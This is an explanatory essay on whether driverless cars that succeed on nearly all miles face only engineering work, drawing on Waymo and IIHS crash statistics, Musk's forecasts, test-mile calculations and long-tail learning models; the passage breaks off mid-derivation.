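# Whether a task solved for nearly all miles or hours leaves only engineering work

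## The claim that only engineering remains

In a driverless car, software does the driving and nobody sits ready to take the wheel. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck steering itself along roads in 1986, and Waymo, which began as a project inside Google, now carries paying passengers in cars with no driver. On an ordinary stretch of road, the software rarely makes a mistake. Someone who hears that a car handles 99.99% of its miles without error will naturally assume that the hard part is over and the rest is routine engineering.

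People draw the same conclusion about translation programs and about software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, because companies have run them for years on public roads, where others can see their mistakes. The dispute is about the *remaining failures*, the ones a deployed system still has after its makers have fixed the common ones.

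### How a driverless car works

The car carries cameras, usually radar, and in Waymo's case lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the readings into a list of what is around the car, such as a cyclist on the right or a red light ahead. Most of this software relies on deep learning. Engineers adjust a large network of numbers using many labelled pictures until it labels new pictures correctly, instead of writing rules for what a cyclist looks like. A detailed map reduces what the software has to detect while driving. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'* describes a guest lecture at MIT by Sacha Arnoud, then a director of engineering at Waymo. He explained that the company can extract traffic lights, signs and house numbers from street imagery beforehand and store them in the car, which leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity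 for things that move.

After the sensing software locates the cyclist, prediction software estimates where she may be in three seconds and how likely each possibility is. It does the same for every other road user. Planning software then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the likely positions, and it repeats the choice many times a second. An error in one stage carries into the next. If the sensing software mistakes a pedestrian for a post, the prediction software doesn't allow for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and the planning software drives the car past at full speed. Some companies now train one large network to go from camera images to a path, which makes the stages less distinct, but the system still has to do all three jobs.

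Driverless cars have two fallbacks for situations their software can't handle. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance responds to the car's requests for help or suggests a path. For example, if the software can't determine which lane to take past some roadworks, the car can halt and ask for help, and a person picks the lane or draws a route for the software to drive. In a *safe stop*, a car that can't go on brings itself to a halt at low risk, ideally at the side of the road. Both fallbacks usually depend on the software detecting that it is in difficulty. If it misreads a scene without detecting a problem, it generally won't request help or stop.

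Finally, the *operating domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the company and its regulators allow the system to drive. Arnoud described extending it to dense city centres such as San Francisco's, and to hard rain, snow and fog, as one of the two big next steps. The domain matters for any success figure because a company can raise the figure by keeping its cars off difficult streets, without changing the software.

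### The inference in three steps

Set out as an argument, the claim that only engineering remains runs like this:

1. The system succeeds in X% of its miles or hours, where X is close to 100.
2. The failures left are of the same kind as the failures its makers have already fixed.
3. The same methods will therefore remove them, at a cost the makers can foresee.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, and the percentage in step 1 does not support that step. Two cars could each fail once in 10,000 miles, so that both succeed in 99.99% of them. Almost all of the first car's failures happen because the software misreads temporary speed signs at roadworks. Engineers can eliminate most of these failures by collecting a few thousand pictures of such signs and retraining the network. The second car has never failed in the same way twice. It fails one week because of a sofa in the road and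 the next because a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, and fixing the first problem doesn't help with the second. The two cars have the same success rate, but their engineers have completely different work left to do. To know which car you have, you need to know what the failures were and whether fixing one helped with others.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who argued in 1960 that machines could not produce high-quality translation unaided, called this kind of mistake the *first-step fallacy*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used the term to criticize AI research as a whole. He argued that people who call an early success a "first step" assume that a successful last step exists and that they are on the way to it. A man who has climbed a hill has no assurance that he'll reach the sky if he keeps going. There may be a serious obstacle further on that the early success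 did not reveal.

That is a good objection to the form of the argument, but the conclusion could still be true. The objection also fits a driverless car less well than it fits Dreyfus's original target, the AI research of the 1960s with its limited demonstrations. A car that has driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel is some way past a first step. Its makers have removed one type of failure after another by much the same method, and a defender of the claim can fairly count that record as evidence about the next type. But the record is evidence only to the extent that the next type resembles the earlier ones, which brings us back to step 2.

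### Engineering work, a new capability, and the case in between

The dispute is hard to settle if people call work "engineering" just because they find it unglamorous. Here, *engineering work* means improving a system with existing methods, using an amount of resources that its developers can estimate in advance. A *new capability* is something the present method cannot provide with any practical amount of data or effort. Neither definition depends on how clever the work is.

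The existing methods for driverless cars are fairly concrete. According to Arnoud, Waymo's engineers run each new version of the software on all the miles the cars have already driven, and then on altered copies of those miles in which another car goes slightly faster or a pedestrian crosses in front. In 2017 this came to 2.5 billion real and altered miles, the equivalent of 25,000 virtual cars. The company also set up a 90-acre mock city on a former air force base to stage situations too rare to wait for, and fed the results into the simulator to make further variations.

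If the remaining failures are engineering work, this routine should reduce each type of failure that engineers work on, at a cost close to the estimate. If the system instead lacks a capability, engineers would keep adding examples of some class of situation without lowering the failure rate in that class, or they would fix one case and the car would fail in a closely related one a month later.

The awkward case lies between these, where known methods would work in principle but would take more resources than anyone has. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each halving of the failure rate requires a company to multiply its total miles driven by 100. A company with 10 million miles that wants three more halvings needs 10 trillion. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 100,000 years to drive them. Simulation might greatly reduce the driving needed, but only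 if the simulated miles contain the situations that matter, which can't be assumed.

By the definitions above, this company needs a new capability, because the test is what somebody can afford. To the people working there, though, it would feel like engineering work for a long time, because the failure rate would fall with every batch of data and no single problem would look insoluble. They could recognize the need only by plotting the improvement against what it cost, since the failure rate would keep falling throughout.

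### The claim and its denials on record

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the car maker Tesla, made the claim plainly at a developer conference held by the chip company Nvidia in March 2015. He said of driverless cars, "I almost view it as a solved problem. We know what to do" (Fortune, 2015). That December he said that Tesla had "all the pieces" and only had to refine them, put them in place and make sure they worked across a huge number of environments, as Korosec (2015) reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. He estimated that the job would take "thousands of people for two years". This closely matches the definition of engineering work, since the methods were said to be known and the labour needed was estimated in advance. His standard for success was a lower probability of an accident than a human driver has.

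In June 2016, Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away. He made one exception, recorded in IndustryWeek's *Musk's Future* (2016), for city driving at 30 to 40 mph, which he called "a little dodgy." That exception is large, because a driverless city taxi may drive at about those speeds much of the time.

Musk and Tesla have also said things that sound like the opposite. In 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years*, he told the Financial Times that Tesla should manage 90 percent of miles within three years but that it was "incredibly hard to get the last few percent". (A year later he repeated the 90 percent and added "For sure highway travel", a remark that Ackerman, in *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*, quotes and that gives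 some idea which miles he was counting on.)

Tesla itself gave the sharpest version, five days before Korosec's article appeared. A magazine had profiled George Hotz, a hacker who built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015) replied that getting a machine-learning system to be 99% correct is relatively easy, while getting it to 99.9999%, "where it ultimately needs to be, is vastly more difficult". That means cutting failures from one in a hundred to one in a million. Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a *nine*, so Tesla was describing four more nines. Its example was a program that recognises dogs in pictures but occasionally labels one a potted plant, an error that would be serious at 70 mph.

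Musk was still making the point ten years later. When Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a set of driving models built around reasoning, he replied that reaching 99% is easy but that it's then "super hard to solve the long tail" (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia’s Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*). The *tail* is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a steady share of what a system encounters. He added that getting from software that "sort of works" to software much safer than a human takes several years (Tesla North, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

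These remarks contradict the "solved problem" ones less than they seem to. In 2015 Tesla said that the missing nines would take "enormous resources to debug over millions of miles", and debugging is a method that already exists. Musk told Korosec much the same when he spoke of billions of corner cases and years of painful bug fixes. So he has denied that the remaining work is small or easy, but has apparently held on to step 2 throughout.

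Musk's forecast, the part of his claim that events could test, was wrong. The two years he allowed for the technology in December 2015 ran out at the end of 2017, but in January 2026 Asianet Newsable described Tesla as having expanded its real-world testing to include driverless robotaxis in Austin. Regulation doesn't explain the gap, since Musk had allowed extra time for it. His claim therefore fails in the form he gave it. Why the forecast failed is harder to say, because he could have underestimated the engineering work, or the task could be one that present-day engineering can't finish.

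Programmers have an old joke about work whose time is badly estimated. The *ninety-ninety rule* holds that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% of the code takes the other 90%. The Jargon File's *Ninety-Ninety Rule* credits it to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs and traces its popularity to a 1985 magazine column by Jon Bentley. Arnoud's version for Waymo was steeper, with the first 90% of the technology taking only 10% of the time and the last 10% requiring ten times the initial effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI side of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, thinks every nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work.

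All of this suggests that the remaining work will be expensive, but it doesn't show that present methods will be insufficient. There is also no particular reason to expect the last tenth of a program to behave like the last ten-thousandth of a car's miles. The Jargon File also includes a more pessimistic maxim, from the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, that the time left until a project is complete tends to become constant. Musk's forecasts partly fit this pattern. He gave five or six years in September 2014, about two in December 2015 and a little under two in June 2016. In 2026 he was still speaking of "several years", though by then about Tesla's competitors. A project that really followed Hartree's law would not be engineering work as defined here, however ordinary each day's tasks were, because nobody could estimate its cost.

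Denials of step 2 itself are harder to find among people who build the cars. Arnoud came close when he named "semantic understanding" as the other big step still facing Waymo. His example was the traffic circle around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, where 12 roads meet. He had driven it many times without incident, and he thought this took much more than perception and vehicle handling, because a driver has to understand local rules and expectations and constantly exchange signals and gestures with everyone else. Still, he presented this as the next thing to build and gave no sign that he thought it couldn't be done.

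Drago Anguelov, a vice-president at Waymo, went further in a 2021 talk. He said that getting machine learning to cope robustly with situations for which there are almost no examples was still an open research problem, and that Waymo had designed its system to compensate with expert knowledge. If that is still true, more ordinary driving data will help least with the remaining failures, because it contains few examples of rare situations. A large enough fleet, however, would encounter rare situations often. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has said that its cars encounter every week or month what a human driver might experience once in a lifetime. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are and how often each one recurs.

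## What a percentage of miles or hours measures

How often a car meets each kind of situation also determines what its success percentage means. Take the *exposure*, which is how often the car meets a given kind of situation per mile, and multiply it by the *per-encounter failure rate*, the share of those meetings in which the car fails. Do this for every kind of situation and add up the results:

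overall failures per mile = Σ (exposure to situation *i* × failure rate in situation *i*)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 99.9% of a car's miles are ordinary, and that it fails on one ordinary mile in 10 million. The other 0.1% are unusual, with flooded streets or police officers directing traffic, and there it fails on one mile in 1,000. If each mile counts as one encounter, the sum is

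(0.999 × 1/10,000,000) + (0.001 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0000011 failures per mile.

This car succeeds on 99.99989% of its miles. Over 10 million miles it fails about 11 times, and 10 of those failures happen on just 10,000 unusual miles. If its engineers made it perfect on ordinary miles, it would still fail 10 times, and its success rate would rise only to 99.99990%. Halving the failure rate on the unusual miles would prevent five failures.

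The failure rate also depends on the operating domain. In a city where 1% of miles are unusual, the same car would fail 101 times in 10 million miles, about nine times as often. A company therefore can't apply its figure to a new city without checking the mix of miles there.

### One car, several percentages

The example car's success rate also depends on the unit counted. The table assumes the car averages 25 mph and drives 50,000 miles a year.

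| Unit | Share without a failure |
|---|---|
| Mile | 99.99989% |
| Five-mile trip | 99.99945% |
| Hour | 99.99725% |
| Unusual mile | 99.9% |
| Year of driving by one car | about 94.6% |

The failures are the same in every row of the table. A fleet of 2,000 such cars would have about 110 failures a year. A passenger might reasonably care about the figure for a trip, and a city government about the figure for a year. An engineer who wants to know what work is left needs the figure for unusual miles, because it is the only one that doesn't improve when the car drives more easy miles.

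Miles and hours can also pull apart. If a company moves its cars from city streets at 25 mph to freeways at 60 mph, and they go on failing equally often per hour, their failures per mile fall by more than half. (Software agents cover no distance, so people who measure them often use the length of a task instead.)

All of these figures count every failure equally. Weighting them by harm means multiplying each product in the sum by the average harm of a failure in that situation. The example car's failures on unusual miles might mostly leave it standing in a lane, while its one failure on ordinary miles is a collision at speed that does 100 times as much damage. The ordinary miles would then account for 100 units of harm and the unusual miles for 10, so counting harm instead of failures would reverse the engineers' priorities.

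Real weights are hard to get. Even a tow isn't a reliable sign of a serious crash, because operators send a truck for any driverless car that can't resume driving itself, whether or not it has much damage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the crash reports that driverless-car operators file with the US government. Only the driverless car needed a tow after 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed one after 159.

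### Human drivers also succeed in nearly every mile

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026*. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 for the same period, based on a higher count of deaths. At NHTSA's rate, people drive about 99.999999% of miles without a death.

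A driverless car that drove 99% of its miles without killing anyone would kill someone every 100 miles, roughly a million times the human rate. At 99.99%, it would still be about 10,000 times as deadly as human drivers. People who quote such percentages usually mean less serious errors. To judge the car from the percentage, readers need to know which errors it counts and how often human drivers make them.

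Large differences can also look tiny when expressed as percentages this close to 100. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* summarises a comparison in which Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The human drivers crashed about three times as often, yet the share of miles without such a crash was 99.99987% for Waymo and 99.99959% for the human drivers.

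### Waymo's safety figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, its term for miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That comes to about 3 serious crashes instead of about 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

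Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road that Waymo's figures cover. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so they weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. They take Waymo's own crash data from the reports that every operator must file with NHTSA.

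The comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once per 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it looks twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with the number of human crashes per mile. The difference is also large in national figures. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

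The correction for unreported crashes is less certain. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. Nobody knows how well this national estimate fits these five cities, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, which probably favours the human drivers.

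The percentage also depends on how often people crash in each place. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49.

The "95%" reduction is based on about three crashes, so it is much less precise than it looks. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a big improvement on human drivers, but the rise from the 92% that Waymo (2026) announced in March, at 170 million miles, is weak evidence of improvement. The count of serious crashes may also grow, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case "unknown"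 until it obtains the report.

The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways to include them. None of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The result is therefore strong evidence about these streets but very little evidence about driving in snow on roads that are new to the cars.

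### What outside researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Most of the rest were too trivial for a human driver to report, so a raw count would unfairly inflate the robotaxis' crash rate compared with that of human drivers.

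Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met the criteria over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to the 82% Waymo itself found, even though the two teams prepared the data differently.

IIHS's results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco result is compatible with Waymo's 90%, since IIHS counted milder crashes over earlier years. It suggests that Waymo's advantage is greater for crashes that injure people than for crashes in general.

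Outsiders can check the figures only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. No other company does, so researchers can't calculate a meaningful crash rate for the others or compare one company with another, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's serious-injury rate at about a tenth of the human rate, but a defender of the data interviewed in the article agrees that the analysis would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo, and says that nobody else has taken it on. IIHS has since done part of that analysis, but only for data up to 2024.

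A subtler criticism is that a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer if the question is how well the software drives, because it takes passengers out of the comparison.

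The breakdown by crash type is more useful here than the totals because it gives some idea of what remains. The human benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. It predicts 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those predicted by the benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already found a 96% reduction in intersection injury crashes at 56.7 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

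In most of these front-to-rear crashes, the other driver probably ran into the robotaxi. Jang looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators and found that the driverless car struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck it from behind. In the national data, human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Abrupt braking can cause other drivers to hit a car from behind, which would make this ratio too favorable to driverless cars, although Jang saw no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact. If other drivers do cause most of the remaining crashes, better software can prevent only some of them, and the crash total overstates how often the robotaxi makes a mistake.

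### Failures that cause no crash

The total also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, blocking a fire engine, or needing a remote worker to get the car out of a junction. Waymo also excludes any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if its car may have contributed. Police records leave out untouched vehicles too, so this exclusion keeps the benchmark comparison with human drivers fair. But it also means that if a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits that crash.

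Regulators can stop a service over such failures. In 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Three of its taxis had entered a closed construction zone, and another reportedly didn't obey a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. If that's right, the most serious restriction on its service in California came from events that wouldn't count in its crash rate.

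Errors that don't cause a crash, such as driving into a closed lane, may be better evidence than crashes of whether only engineering work remains. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane has misread the scene or chosen badly, even if by luck it hits nothing. Engineers learn little about the limits of its software when another driver runs into the back of it while it is waiting.

### How many miles it takes to confirm a rare rate

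A safe car produces few failures to count, so its failure rate is hard to measure. The simplest case is a car that hasn't failed at all. If its true failure rate is *F* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *F*, you need enough miles to make that chance 5% or less. For small *F*, that is about 3/*F* miles, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show that a car fails less than once in a million miles, you need about three million miles with no failure.

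In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. They wrote the formula as

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

where *C* is the confidence required and *R* is the share of miles without a failure. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, which makes *R* 99.9999989%. With *C* at 95%, the answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. (At the 2026 rate of 1.02, the requirement rises to about 294 million miles.)

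The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. Under Kalra and Paddock's more general formula, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate itself requires counting deaths, and the relative margin of error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. If a car were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that statistically.

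The task is far easier for injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it does no worse than the human rate of reported injuries. By the square-root rule, Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes give its injury rate to within about 15%, and IIHS's 64 crashes give the IIHS rate to within about 25%. So Waymo's claim about injuries is well supported for the streets it covers. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it doesn't have enough miles to support one.

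Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release still holds, but their figure of 12.5 years is out of date. Waymo said in March 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years. Waymo reached that pace by carrying paying passengers, so the public was exposed to any risk while the evidence was still being collected.

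*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who stresses that the calculation also requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Waymo repeatedly revises its software and hardware, and it pools the miles of all versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. Its record is therefore an average over several systems, weighted toward recent ones because they have driven the most. Applying that average to next month's update would take a bold assumption, although Waymo tests each version before release.

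The rule of three requires more miles when it is applied to a single kind of situation. Suppose a car meets a certain type of roadworks once in 100,000 miles. To show that it fails in fewer than 1% of those meetings, its makers need 300 meetings without a failure, or 30 million miles. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's whole rider-only record up to June 2026, and the result would cover only that type of roadworks. A company can thus be quite sure of its overall injury rate while its road miles provide very little evidence about how its cars handle most of the rare situations they meet.

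### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure

While a company still has human drivers in its cars, it can report another number, the miles driven per *disengagement*. A disengagement occurs when the person behind the wheel takes over from the software, or the software hands over control. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually, and journalists and investors ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

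The ranking favors companies that test on easy roads. With identical software, the example car from the start of this section would go about 909,000 miles between failures in its first city and about 99,000 in its second. A company's figure also depends on its test drivers. A cautious driver takes over whenever a situation looks doubtful, so a company can improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which makes the testing more dangerous. And a takeover is only the driver's guess that something was about to go wrong. To check the guess, engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done if left alone, and the published count doesn't include their findings.

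Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites heavy overreporting of routine deactivations with no bearing on safety as a reason for replacing the reports.

Miles per event is also an awkward scale, even when the events are well defined. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes, but the same increase from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter. Waymo reports crashes per million miles for this reason.

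The worst problem with counting disengagements is that the count stops when commercial service starts. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* notes that the state doesn't require disengagement reports for cars in commercial service. A driverless car also has nobody at the wheel to take over. Requests for remote assistance are the nearest equivalent, but they leave out cases in which a watchful driver would have stepped in unasked.

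California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The draft described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* replaced annual disengagement reports with regular reports of system failures. According to Inside Global Tech, the final rules require companies, depending on their permit, to report system failures, cars that get stuck, collisions, miles driven and traffic violations. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The state's records could now include a robotaxi that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything, along with the mileage needed to calculate the rate of such events.

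## How fast rare failures yield to more data

When a company finds a rare failure, it usually collects more examples and retrains the software. How much the extra data helps depends mostly on how quickly situations get rarer as one goes down the list from the most common. In simple models of learning, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, needs between ten and ten billion times as much data.

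### When one sighting is enough

Rank every situation that a car can meet, from the most common to the rarest. In a *Zipf distribution*, which takes its name from the linguist George Zipf and his work on word counts, the situation at rank *i* has probability

*p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^(−*b*), with *b* greater than 1.

If *b* is 2, the situation at rank 10 is 100 times rarer than the one at rank 1, and the situation at rank 1,000 is a million times rarer. A smaller *b* means a heavier tail, because the probabilities fall more slowly with rank and the rare situations together make up more of the total.

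Now take the best learner one could hope for, which handles a situation correctly for ever after seeing it once. A situation with probability *p* turns up about once in 1/*p* samples. After *T* samples, the learner has therefore met most of the situations with *p* above 1/*T* and few of those below. The rank at which *p* drops to 1/*T* is roughly *T*^(1/*b*). Adding up the probabilities of everything past that rank gives

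unseen share ∝ *T*^(−(*b*−1)/*b*).

With *b* = 2, the exponent is one half. Going from 1 million to 4 million samples moves the boundary from roughly rank 1,000 to rank 2,000 and halves the unseen share. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes learning curves in general this way, with a frontier that moves deeper into the tail as the learner gets more resources.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the same case exactly. The learner fails on its next sample only if the situation is new to it, so after *n* samples its expected error is

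Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ,

which is the chance that situation *i* has stayed away *n* times and then appears, added up over all situations. For a Zipf distribution this sum falls with the exponent above. Hutter checked it on artificial data with *b* = 2 and *b* = 1.1, where the theory predicts exponents of 0.5 and about 0.09, and the fitted curves matched closely except at very small *n*.

The exponent depends on the shape of the tail, and other shapes give different rates. If there are only *m* situations and all are equally common, the error falls as *e*^(−*n*/*m*), faster than any power law. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls about as 1/*n*. Hutter also tried the first 20,469 words of a real book, in which more than half of the distinct words occur only once. A power law fitted the error fairly well at first, but then the error dropped faster than the fit because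 the text has a finite number of words.

It is an assumption that driving situations follow a Zipf distribution. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, finding that a power law with one or two parameters describes the random variation in how people and autonomous vehicles drive, including the rare extremes. This makes power-law tails in driving more believable, but the finding is about how drivers behave, while *b* here depends on how often a car meets situations such as a flooded street.

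### Counting the situations seen once

A company can estimate its unseen share without knowing *b*. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, takes the number of kinds seen exactly once and divides it by the number of samples. It works because the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* samples is Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Divide that by *n* and you have Hutter's error formula for *n* − 1 samples. (Hutter notes that his model is formally the same as one from 1981 for the chance of discovering a new species.)

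An example from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, shows how the estimate is useful. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that has one unsafe surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. In the first version, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second version, there are 100,000 kinds, each appearing once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those improves the car from 1 million miles per surprise to 1.01 million.

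Both versions produce about 1,000 surprises during the test, so the Good–Turing estimate can distinguish them but the failure rate can't. In the first version, almost no kind of surprise will have appeared just once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so about 99% of later surprises should be new as well. An engineer could work this out from the test log in an afternoon if she could decide which surprises are of the same kind, but that is difficult. She will find more novelty if she counts a mattress and a sofa on the road as two kinds than if she counts both as furniture. She should treat them as one kind if fixing one fixes the other.

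In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes a related, practical estimate borrowed from software testing, where engineers have long used the rate at which new bugs appear to predict how many are left. For a driverless car, he would count only surprises that expose a gap in what its makers knew or planned for, not ordinary programming mistakes. If surprises arrive every hour in testing, they will probably keep arriving every hour after launch. A rising rate could mean that the software has got worse or that the outside world has changed.

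Koopman concludes from the second version of his example that a heavy tail puts a ceiling on what a company can achieve by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He makes the claim tentatively. The slide that introduces the idea has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" make this simple process inadequate.

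The ceiling in his example isn't permanent either. After a trillion miles, the second car would also have met nearly every kind of surprise about ten times. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that any real tail has to end somewhere, just as an insurer's payouts can't exceed the total value of what it covers. But at Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, even the first 100 billion miles would take some 480 years. A company that recorded a million customers' cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would need ten. So whether the second car's surprises are engineering work depends partly on how fast the company trying to fix them can collect miles, and on whether a recording of a person driving is as useful as a failure of the software itself.

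### Mobileye's argument that rare cases need far more

A real network rarely learns to handle a situation from one example. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that the rarer a situation is, the more examples of it a network needs. Both work at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They start from the fact that an ordinary driving scene often allows several correct actions. A driver behind a slow van can overtake or wait, and the recording shows only which she chose.

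The model is a small network that assigns one of two labels to each scene. One common type of scene makes up 90% of the data. Both labels are right for it, so the recorded label is picked at random with equal odds. The other 10% is a Zipf tail of rare scenes, each with one right label. The network learns by *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method, which adjusts the network's numbers slightly after each example to make the recorded label more likely.

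A rare scene with probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* examples. Each appearance pushes the relevant number in the network in the same direction, so together they add up to a signal of about *pT*.

Most of the other examples show the common scene. Because its labels are random, its pushes go in both directions and average zero, but they don't cancel exactly. Someone who takes *T* steps left or right at random typically ends up about √*T* steps from the start, and the leftover noise grows in the same way. Only part of each push lands on the number that matters for the rare scene, which reduces the noise to about √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is then

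*pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*).

The network learns the rare scene reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes

*T* ≈ 1/(*d* *p*²) examples.

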